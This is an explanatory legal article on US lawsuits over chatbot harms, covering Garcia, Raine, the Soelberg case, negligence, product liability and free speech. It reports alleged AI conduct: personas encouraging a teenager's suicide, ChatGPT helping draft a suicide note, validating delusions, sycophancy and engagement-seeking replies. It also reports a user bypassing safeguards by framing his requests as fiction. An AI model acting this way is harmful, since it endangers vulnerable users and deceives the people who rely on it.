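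Doe also wants a longer-term order that would stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and generating diagnostic-style analyses like those about her, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Such an order would affect far more people than a suspension, including users who only want help understanding a painful break-up. Edelson PC (2026), her law firm, described the suit on 27 May as the first over AI-facilitated stalking, but did not mention any result from the 6 May hearing. No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI is liable.

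### Chatbots in the workplace

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, including harassment based on sex or race that is severe or pervasive enough to change an employee's working conditions. It generally applies to employers with at least 15 employees. No US court appears to have decided whether an employer is liable under Title VII when a chatbot it deployed harasses an employee.

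The closest cases concern customers and contractors. Under a regulation of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, an employer may be responsible for sexual harassment by non-employees if it knew or should have known of the conduct and did not take prompt corrective action. How much control the employer had also matters. In *Lockard v. Pizza Hut* (1998), a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a waitress whose manager had ordered her to keep serving two customers after she told him that one had pulled her hair.

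An even better analogy comes from *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), in which a nurse complained of harassment by a doctor who was an independent contractor. Judge Frank Easterbrook imagined a patient who kept a macaw that bit and scratched women but not men. The hospital would be responsible for exposing women to the bird, even though the bird was not an employee and nobody could reason with it. On this view, a chatbot's lack of intent is no defence for the employer, because the employer chose the chatbot and can switch it off.

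Courts disagree about this approach. In *Bivens v. Zep* (2025), the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee held that an employer is liable for a customer's harassment only if it wanted the harassment or was substantially certain that it would happen. An employee in those states could argue that this rule should not apply to a chatbot, because the chatbot is part of the workplace the employer created. If that argument failed, she might have to show that managers kept using the chatbot after learning that it would almost certainly harass her again.

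She would also have to show that the harassment happened because of her sex or race. This is easier if the chatbot propositions only women or repeatedly uses racial slurs than if it makes the same crude jokes to everyone. One offensive reply would rarely be enough to support a claim. If a colleague used the chatbot to write the messages, the court could apply the ordinary rules on harassment by co-workers.

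Employees who review users' abuse of personas would probably have a harder case, because reading it is their job. In *Lyle v. Warner Brothers* (2006), the California Supreme Court rejected a state-law harassment claim by a writers' assistant on the television comedy *Friends*. Most of the writers' sexual talk was not aimed at her or other women at work, and their work included writing jokes about sex. A reviewer would have a stronger claim if managers gave the worst sexual material only to women.

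## Can victims sue for negligence or a defective product?

Most families who sue over a persona's words mainly claim that the company was careless or that its product was defective, rather than relying on speech offences such as solicitation, because these claims don't require anyone to have intended the words. A jury can decide that the company should have tested its chatbot better without finding that anyone wanted a user to die. If the victim has died, relatives can usually sue for their own loss (wrongful death) and bring the claim the victim could have brought (a survival action).

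Some lawyers add speech offences to negligence and product claims anyway. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing many of the families suing OpenAI, announced three lawsuits in October that allege manslaughter and deliberate encouragement of suicide as well as negligence and product liability. If a judge rejects the added claims for lack of intent, the negligence and product claims can continue.

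### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out the facts as she alleged them, which the judge had to assume were true.

Sewell downloaded Character.AI on 14 April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated suitable for children of 12 and over. He talked to characters that presented themselves as a teacher and a licensed therapist, but mostly to characters based on the TV series *Game of Thrones*. Some of these conversations were romantic or sexual. One character, based on Daenerys Targaryen, asked him to stay faithful to her. He wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without her and that they both became depressed when apart.

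Within a couple of months he had become withdrawn, and he left his school's junior basketball team. He later paid $9.99 a month for the app's premium version. A therapist, unaware that he used Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and attributed them to social media. On 23 February 2024, his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the Daenerys character that he would come home to her. The chatbot asked him to do so as soon as possible. He asked what would happen if he came home right now, and it replied, "please do my sweet king". He killed himself moments later.

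The final exchange does not mention suicide, so a filter for words about self-harm would probably have missed it. Garcia's case therefore depended heavily on what the company could have done earlier, such as checking his age. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death, intentional infliction of emotional distress, unjust enrichment and violation of Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

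On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service, not a product. The judge accepted that some of Garcia's complaints were about expression, including the sexual conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide, but others were about the app itself, such as its failure to confirm users' ages. She held that Character.AI was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

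This distinction is hard to apply because the alleged harm to Sewell came from the characters' words. According to Law360, the judge said the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects". That reasoning is persuasive for age checks, which might have kept a 14-year-old off the app. It is less persuasive for a claim that the app should have been designed to produce gentler dialogue, because almost any objection to what a character said could be restated as an objection to the design that allowed it.

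The negligence claims also survived. Conway reasoned that releasing the app to the public created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the characters' output was protected speech. She also allowed the claims against Google to continue.

The judge dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but left her main claims intact. Futurism suggested that intentional infliction is difficult to prove when the person who suffered the distress has died.

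Law professor Eric Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) that early rulings like this one might give plaintiffs "false hope". Character Technologies wanted an appeals court to review the order before trial, but Conway refused permission in July 2025. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle on undisclosed terms with Garcia and with families who had sued in Texas, Colorado and New York. As a result, no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Sewell's death, and no appeals court decided whether Conway was right to treat it as a product.

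### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The next major rulings may come from San Francisco, where dozens of plaintiffs are suing OpenAI. In the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April.

The Raines allege that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They allege that it gave him information about methods from January, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and helped him draft a suicide note. It also repeatedly advised him to seek help. According to the Raines, OpenAI's monitoring software kept flagging his messages, but the company did nothing.

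The couple's amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* contains seven claims. Two allege defective design and two allege failure to warn, with one of each pair based on strict liability and the other on negligence. The remaining three are a wrongful death claim, a survival action and a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law.

California allows one judge to handle similar cases from different counties. In November 2025, seven sets of plaintiffs asked for this in eight cases, including *Raine*. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued OpenAI on behalf of the estate of a woman killed by her son. Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request on 3 February 2026, as recorded in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). He included 12 cases in the new proceeding, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding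 No. 5431 (JCCP 5431), and paused further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over.

Five of the eight original cases concern deaths, and in the other three, living users allege psychological harm. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of those who died as 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Age checks and parental controls could have helped Adam Raine but not the 48-year-old.

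Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 coordinated cases before him by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). He does not appear to have ruled on a demurrer, California's version of a motion to dismiss, or set a trial date. More cases may follow. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports four new private suits in San Francisco on 14 October, which the lawyers expected to join the coordinated proceeding.

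### Product, service or idea?

The most important precedent on ideas as products is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had gathered after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the book's American publisher, claiming that the book contained false information. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, rejected their product liability claim because product liability law covers physical things, not the ideas and expression in a book. It also held that a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

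The court addressed earlier rulings that aeronautical charts were products. It compared a chart to a compass, a technical tool that people use directly, and a book to instructions for using a compass. It said software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also be a product.

ChatGPT could fall on either side of this line. If it wrongly tells someone that a mushroom is safe to eat, its answer closely resembles the encyclopedia. If it forms an intimate relationship with a lonely teenager and fails to respond to signs of danger, it looks more like a malfunctioning tool. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies relied on rulings like *Winter* to argue that the First Amendment bars such claims over harmful media, including claims over suicides. AEI, an American think tank, says there is a "mountain" of precedent for this argument.

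The lawsuit over 15-year-old Mathias Habib, who died in April 2026, will test the distinction. His family, from Lebanon, alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about the Stoic emperor Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" appeared 32 times in three sessions. According to the lawsuit, Mathias asked ChatGPT in March 2026 whether he should kill himself, and it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

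Mathias's family has a stronger case over how ChatGPT behaved after he disclosed that he was thinking of suicide than over the Stoic ideas about death. A bookshop could have sold him the works of Seneca without becoming liable for those ideas. The family also alleges that ChatGPT introduced dark ideas unprompted to keep him engaged. That is a criticism of the design, but the family would have to prove that OpenAI's design choices caused the behaviour.

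OpenAI also argues in its filings that ChatGPT is a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict product liability developed for manufactured goods and generally does not apply to services, such as medical treatment or legal advice. Ayanian notes that courts have typically seen software as a service.

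Courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California judge dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook connects people and was therefore more like a service. Later that year, a federal judge in California looked at each feature the plaintiffs challenged instead of classifying entire platforms as products or services. *Garcia* is closer to this feature-by-feature approach, under which a missing parental control could be a product defect even if a conversation is not.

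A ruling for OpenAI on this point would end the strict liability claims, but ordinary negligence does not require a product. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) goes further and predicts that such a ruling would be "dispositive". If Judge Schulman followed *Jacobs*, the Raines might need to rewrite their negligence claims, which are for defective design and failure to warn, as ordinary negligence.

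### What makes a design defective?

If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs still have to show that its design was defective. California has two tests, both from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978):

- **Consumer expectations:** A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk and benefit:** A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater.

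California courts use the consumer test only when everyday experience is enough to judge a product's safety. The test could help families, since few people expect a homework assistant to help write a suicide note. But OpenAI can argue that jurors need experts to tell them how safe a language model can be. If the court agrees, the jury would use the other test and consider whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost and whether it would have made the product less useful.

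Many states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), though evidence of a safer design still helps a plaintiff there.

In their San Francisco petition, the plaintiffs allege that several of ChatGPT's features are dangerous, including its memory for intimate details, its display of human-like empathy and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with and flatter users. They also object that it prolongs conversations and is available at all hours. Some of these features are stronger evidence of a defect than others. Many people benefit from a service available at night, and memory can make an assistant much more useful. Sycophancy is easier to attack because telling someone that a delusion is true has little obvious benefit.

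OpenAI could argue that nobody designed any particular reply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar observation in an April 2025 essay quoted by National Law Review. He wrote that a video game character says a line because a person programmed it to, but that even a generative model's developers do not know precisely why it produces one word rather than another. The National Law Review article suggests that the usual analysis of design defects may therefore fit these models poorly.

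A model still has a design, since its developer shapes its behaviour through training and instructions. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, so the company could evidently change that trait after release. It is harder for a plaintiff to prove that a different design would have prevented the particular replies that caused the harm.

The Raines allege that OpenAI used to have a safeguard that ended conversations about suicide and removed it before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used. If so, OpenAI had already built the safer design. OpenAI could respond that ending the conversation may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. That is a serious argument, and a jury would probably need experts to assess the risks and benefits.

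Plaintiffs may also point to safety features that companies added later. OpenAI announced parental controls after the Raines sued, and Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat. Courts usually exclude evidence of later improvements when it is offered to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make them. But the California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's rule does not apply to strict liability claims. This gives the families another reason to want ChatGPT classified as a product.

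### Warnings

A company can be liable for failing to warn even if its design was reasonable. In California, a plaintiff suing under strict liability must show that the company knew of the risk or could have known of it from the scientific knowledge of the time. The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference.

A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes does little to warn users about emotional dependence or delusions. Mathias Habib's father said that his son "wouldn't have touched it" if he had known of a risk, according to The San Francisco Focal. OpenAI could reply that teenagers often ignore warnings and that one may not deter someone who is already suicidal.

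A warning to parents might work better. Sewell Setzer's parents had noticed that he was unwell, taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. With a warning about companion chatbots, they and the therapist might have known what to look for.

Parents may not have chosen the chatbot their child uses. Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that a North Carolina couple are suing Google over Gemini on school-issued Chromebooks. They allege that Gemini led their 13-year-old daughter into an obsession and "coached" her suicide plot. If the school supplied the chatbot, Google may argue that it only had to warn the school. The parents can answer that the school could not monitor their daughter's conversations.

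### A duty of care

California negligence law requires everyone to use reasonable care to avoid injuring others, but courts make exceptions for policy reasons. They consider how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected to the defendant's conduct and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

The plaintiffs' strongest argument is that the harm was foreseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations showing signs of suicidal planning, which would be more than a million people. It published that figure after Adam Raine's death, so the figure does not prove what OpenAI knew while he was alive. But the company's monitoring software was scoring messages for signs of self-harm before he died, which suggests that OpenAI had anticipated the danger.

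OpenAI's best precedent may be *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988). Kenneth Nally, aged 24, killed himself after receiving counselling from pastors at his church. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist. The California Supreme Court held that counsellors who were not professional therapists had no duty to prevent a suicide. OpenAI could argue that a general-purpose chatbot has even less responsibility for a user than a pastor has for a member of his church. In the Florida State University case, it makes a similar argument about its duty to warn.

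The families can reply that ChatGPT made the danger worse, not just that it failed to prevent a suicide. *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) supports them. A Los Angeles radio station offered money to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers raced after him and forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because its broadcasts had created the risk.

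Like the station in *Weirum*, a chatbot responds to events as they happen and affects what a listener does next. But the station had openly encouraged people to hurry, and its staff chose the words. Courts have since read *Weirum* narrowly, including in *McCollum*, the case over Ozzy Osbourne's music. The families' argument is strongest where ChatGPT actively helped a user after receiving clear warnings of danger.

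### When a suicide or killing intervenes

Causation may be the hardest element to prove, and both negligence and strict liability require it. In California, the defendant's conduct or product must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, but need not have been the only cause.

In its November 2025 defence to the Raines' claims, OpenAI called Adam's death devastating but denied responsibility. It said he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and had obtained information about suicide from other sources, including another AI service. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and he got around its safeguards by pretending he was creating a character. The company also said that he had broken its terms of use and that people he reached out to had ignored him.

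Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not excuse OpenAI if ChatGPT made his condition substantially worse, because a defendant is responsible for injuring a vulnerable person even if a stronger person would have been unharmed. But those thoughts, and his use of other sources, make it harder to prove that he would otherwise have lived. A breach of the terms of use is a weaker defence, since California generally holds companies responsible for misuse they could have foreseen. Any fault of Adam's would normally reduce the damages rather than defeat the claim.

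The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that the safeguards worked at least some of the time and that Adam had other sources of help. They also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger, yet allegedly kept giving him harmful replies.

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made an exception for cases where the defendant's negligence causes a mental condition that produces an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. The exception usually doesn't apply if the person understood what they were doing and could control it. Plaintiffs could present expert evidence about the victim's mental state, or argue that the traditional rule makes little sense when suicide is the danger the company should have guarded against.

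OpenAI's argument in *Raine* about prior illness may be weaker against the Habib family. Tech Justice Law says that Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. However, the absence of another known cause does not prove that ChatGPT was the cause.

When a chatbot user kills someone else, the causal chain between the chatbot and the victim's death includes another person's decision. On 5 August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Both estates are suing OpenAI. First County Bank represents Adams's estate in the coordinated California cases. Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued in federal court in San Francisco on 29 December 2025.

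Lyons alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, supported his belief that he had computer chips in his brain and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Her complaint uses the language of the consumer expectations test to argue that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and put "identified individuals" in danger (quoted in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026).

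OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because of the similar case in state court. It relied on the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows this in exceptional circumstances. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He found "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one, and said OpenAI had repeatedly misstated the law.

Seeborg's reasoning shows how much causation depends on the particular victim. In a passage quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he explained that ChatGPT might have caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions, yet not have caused Soelberg's suicide by encouraging self-harm, or the reverse. OpenAI might also have known about one risk but not the other, which would affect the failure-to-warn claims.

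Adams's estate faces another difficulty with its failure-to-warn claim, because a warning on Soelberg's screen might never have reached her. Its design claim does not require her to have used ChatGPT, because the California Supreme Court extended strict liability to injured bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). In that case, an allegedly defective car went out of control and hit another vehicle.

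Hagens Berman, the law firm representing Soelberg's estate, correctly lists the April order as the denial of a motion to dismiss, but that motion concerned which court should hear the dispute. Seeborg did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product, whether its design was defective or whether it caused either death. The firm's page now names William Orrick as the assigned judge.

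## Is a persona's output protected as free speech?

A family that proves negligence or a defective design may still lose if the First Amendment bars damages for a chatbot's words. The amendment restricts only the government, but a court exercises government power when it orders one private party to pay another. The Supreme Court applied that principle in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a libel award against the newspaper.

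The free-speech defence combines three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the output is speech, whose right is at stake (the company's, the persona author's or the listener's), and whether a damages award would violate that right. Output can count as speech without giving the company a defence. For example, a newspaper's false accusation is speech, but the newspaper may still have to pay damages for it.

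### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Character Technologies asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss *Garcia*, arguing that its users had a right to receive the characters' words, rather than claiming its own right to publish them. Goldman points out that this argument let the company avoid saying whether it was the publisher. Admitting that it was could hurt it in a defamation case.

Megan Garcia replied that words are speech only if a person meant to communicate something by them. Bomboy (2025) recounts in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* that her lawyers cited a 1980s case about Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners, who had trained him to make sounds like human speech and asked the public for contributions, objected when Augusta, Georgia, made them buy a business licence. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions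 bind trial judges in Florida, refused in a footnote to consider Blackie's own right to free speech because he was not a "person". Character Technologies answered that the humorous footnote did not address listeners' rights.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that users have a right to receive speech and that the company could assert that right for them. But the Free Speech Center reported that she was "not prepared" to hold that the characters' output was speech "at this stage".

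Conway thought the company had not explained its position well enough. It had compared Character.AI to video games, which the Supreme Court held to be protected speech in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025) quotes a passage in which she wrote that the question was how Character.AI resembled protected media, not whether it did. She added that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

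Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and remove posts. Barrett thought the First Amendment protects a company that uses an algorithm to carry out its own decisions about what to remove. She suggested the answer might be different if the company let an AI tool decide which posts were hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI tool's decisions.

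AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) objects that Barrett was discussing companies' editorial rights over other people's posts, while *Garcia* concerned users' right to receive new text. The objection is fair because a listener's right does not obviously depend on whether a human made an editorial choice.

The Courthouse News headline overstated the ruling, as did Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman, who called it the first ruling that "AI chat is not speech". Conway rejected the defence on the arguments before her and could have changed her mind after seeing evidence. A trial judge's ruling also doesn't bind other judges. But it had a large practical effect, because the company had hoped to end the case before it had to hand over evidence or face a jury.

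Character Technologies then asked for permission to appeal immediately. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a federal judge can allow this if the case depends on a debatable question of law and an early answer might significantly speed it up. Conway refused in July 2025. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports her reasoning that the case would continue even if the company won the appeal, and that the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations. The January 2026 settlement ended any chance of a later appeal.

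### Arguments for protection

Supporters of protection do not generally claim that the AI itself has rights. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson base protection on the rights of companies and users. A company may have rights in the output because it created the program. Users have a right to read the output and to use the program to express themselves. The three think users' rights are probably the stronger basis for protection.

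*Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which the digital-rights groups CDT and EFF filed in *Garcia*, makes the companies' case in more detail. It begins with ELIZA, an early chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum programmed to respond to the words "my mother" by asking about other family members. Weizenbaum could not predict everything ELIZA would produce, since it often repeated users' own words, but its rules reflected his choices. Modern developers make comparable choices when they train and instruct a model. CDT and EFF compare these choices to a cable company's selection of channels, which the Supreme Court has treated as speech even though the company does not control every programme.

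This argument is more convincing for some outputs than for others. If a company trains its model to criticise abortion, the criticism is recognisably the company's message. But Character Technologies would hardly have wanted to claim the Daenerys character's last words to Sewell Setzer as its own message. If it had, Garcia could more easily have blamed the company for them.

A persona author's description of a character is as clearly speech as a short story is. FIRE (2025) compared talking to the Daenerys character to reading interactive fan fiction or meeting an impersonator in costume. The character's replies are harder to classify as the author's expression, because most authors on Character.AI write little more than a greeting and the model produces the rest.

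Users have a good claim that the output is their own speech when they ask for a particular piece of writing, such as a poem or a polite note to a noisy neighbour. CDT and EFF go further and argue that someone who confides in a chatbot configured to be comforting has implicitly directed it to offer help. Taken to its limit, this argument would make a suicidal teenager partly the author of a reply that encouraged suicide, which few courts are likely to accept.

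The listener's right is the most promising basis for protection because it does not require an author who has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Court relied on the rights of the Americans receiving the mail, not those of its foreign senders. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Court held that listeners can sue only if they have a specific connection to the speaker, but a user who has talked to the same persona for months could probably meet that requirement.

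Supporters also worry about what the government could do if AI output had no protection. FIRE asks whether the government could make AI systems omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black American pilots of the Second World War, or stop them from writing campaign material for challengers. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that protecting output as speech is better than letting the government decide what AI may output.

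*R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992) partly answers this worry. The Supreme Court held that even where the government may ban a type of speech, such as insults likely to start a fight, it generally may not ban only the viewpoints it dislikes. But a court would have to extend that rule before it covered output that was not speech at all.

### Arguments against protection

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that when ChatGPT produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights is communicating. Unlike a video game, whose designers intend to tell a particular story, a language model can produce almost any opinion, including many that neither its developer nor its user has considered. In Salib's view, the model's answers are no more the developer's speech than a child's remarks are the parents'. He would still protect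 people's ability to speak and listen with the help of AI, but under less demanding standards than those for direct restrictions on speech.

Bergman makes a similar argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. He calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and says that a chatbot is "on its own" once its designers have set some rough parameters. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two other AI researchers, who wrote that language models' output "is not grounded in communicative intent". But developers now train assistants much more deliberately in what to say and how to say it, so it has become harder to argue that the output has no human intention behind it.

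FIRE answers the argument about intent by citing Garcia's own complaint, which alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control all C.AI characters". Claimants who stress the company's control to show fault also make the output look more like the company's expression. Companies that invoke the First Amendment have the opposite problem, because arguing that the output expresses human choices makes it harder to deny that someone chose to encourage a suicide.

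FIRE also relies on *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that choosing who may march in a parade is expression, even if the organisers have no single clear message. Salib's supporters could reply that the organisers knew which groups were marching and what they stood for, whereas a developer does not see a persona's reply before the user does.

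FIRE also argues that if an AI's output is not speech, it cannot make a false statement about anyone, and defamation lawsuits such as *Walters* make no sense. That does not necessarily follow, because defamation depends on what a reader would reasonably understand from the words, while First Amendment protection depends on whose freedom the state is restricting. A sentence could ruin someone's reputation without being an exercise of anyone's constitutional rights.

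Salib's argument is stronger against a company that claims to be the speaker than against a user who wants to read the output, because people can learn from a text that nobody meant to write. Salib would also give listeners some protection, so in practice he disagrees with Volokh, Lemley and Henderson partly about how strong that protection should be.

### When could a court award damages?

A jury ordered the Westboro Baptist Church to pay a dead Marine's father for the distress it caused by picketing his son's funeral. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court set the award aside because the picketers' signs mainly concerned public issues, but it added that speech on purely private matters receives less protection. A companion chatbot's declaration of love to one user seems purely private. A company could reply that the declaration is fiction, which the First Amendment generally protects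 even when it doesn't concern public issues.

According to AEI, Character Technologies argued that every claim in *Garcia* must fail unless the characters' words belonged to an unprotected category such as incitement or obscenity. But in *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit upheld damages of more than $4 million against a magazine for negligently publishing a "gun for hire" advertisement, which a man had used to find people to kill his business partner. The court held that the First Amendment allowed liability because the advertisement's wording made the danger obvious. *Braun* shows that a publisher can be liable for negligence over published words. It does not settle the question for personas, because advertisements receive less protection than fiction.

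Garcia's complaint about the lack of age checks raised fewer free-speech problems, because a company can check a user's age without changing what any character says to adults. Goldman disagreed, arguing that an app's design is itself expression and that the First Amendment barred the government from requiring age checks online, so an app could not be defective for lacking them. Soon afterwards, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age-check requirement in *Paxton*, which undermines his argument at least for sexual material.

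Goldman has better support for his view that design and content are hard to separate. In *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard* (2025), a federal judge in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox was addictive. The plaintiffs said the defendants could have fixed the defective features without changing any content. The judge compared requiring such fixes to banning authors from ending chapters on cliffhangers. That comparison fits a feature that makes a story exciting, but not a missing age check.

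The remedy matters too. Garcia sought both damages and a court order changing how Character.AI's chatbots worked. Such an order could directly restrict what millions of other users receive, while damages for one family would affect those users only if the company changed its product to avoid further lawsuits, as it probably would. Relying on listeners' rights was awkward in *Garcia* because the listener had died. Goldman, who thinks chatbot output is clearly speech, was extremely uncomfortable defending a right to receive words that the listener had allegedly become addicted to and used for self-harm.

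### Songs, games and television

Defendants in chatbot cases often cite older lawsuits over songs, games and television. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), John McCollum's parents blamed his death on Ozzy Osbourne's music, including the song "Suicide Solution." The California appeals court held that the First Amendment barred their claims because the lyrics did not meet the *Brandenburg* test for incitement. It noted that reasonable people understand lyrics as figurative rather than as orders.

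In *Watters v. TSR* (1990), Sheila Watters alleged that her son had become so absorbed in the game Dungeons and Dragons that he lost touch with reality and killed himself. The trial judge ruled for the game's publisher partly on First Amendment grounds. The appeals court upheld the result under Kentucky negligence law without deciding the constitutional question, so the case is weaker authority on free speech than its frequent citation in defendants' briefs suggests.

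Courts have also rejected claims that entertainment caused violence. In *Zamora v. Columbia Broadcasting System* (1979), a federal judge in Florida dismissed a lawsuit alleging that a boy had killed an elderly neighbour because he was addicted to television violence. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), the family of a murdered Texas state trooper sued over an album by the rapper Tupac Shakur. The judge rejected the claim, fearing that making record companies police their music would leave "only the most bland, least controversial music". FIRE predicts that liability would have the same effect on AI.

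One reason behind these decisions is that a singer or broadcaster addresses a mass audience and knows nothing about the individual listener. The court in *McCollum* stressed that Osbourne had not interacted with particular listeners or urged them to act in real time. This reason applies less well to a persona, because a companion chatbot interacts with a particular user, who may have told it that they are planning suicide.

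The other reason is that liability to one vulnerable listener could deprive everyone else of the same work. A record company cannot remove a song only for suicidal people, but a deployer can change a persona's replies to one user without changing anyone else's. Systems that detect suicidal users make mistakes, however, and may interrupt a novelist writing a suicide scene. Liability would therefore still discourage some lawful speech, though probably less than a duty to withdraw a song or television programme would.

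Companies can answer that interactive fiction is nothing new. In *Brown*, Justice Antonin Scalia compared video games to choose-your-own-adventure books, which have let young readers decide the plot since at least 1969. But those books give every reader the same prewritten pages. Dungeons and Dragons is closer to a chat with an AI persona because the players improvise and a "dungeon master" adapts the story to them. TSR, the game's publisher, sold the rules but took no part in the games, whereas Character Technologies provided the model that played the other characters.

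Personal conversation can still have First Amendment protection. In *Melchert-Dinkel*, the Minnesota Supreme Court struck down the state's bans on advising and encouraging suicide even though the defendant had written privately to vulnerable people. A persona's adaptation to its user is therefore a good reason not to apply the song and game cases automatically, but it does not prove that the output is unprotected.

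### Rulings since *Garcia*

Courts had given no definitive guidance on this question by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and none appears to have settled it since. The July ruling in *Starbuck v. Google* did not decide it.

Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports a more recent decision, in which a federal judge in California again refused to block a state law that bars social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without parental consent. The judge told Meta, Google and TikTok that the First Amendment does not protect predictive algorithms that show users "interesting" content. Claimants could argue that a persona also responds to what holds a user's attention. But a persona produces new sentences rather than arranging existing posts as a feed does, so a judge could accept that ruling and still find that a persona's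 output is speech.

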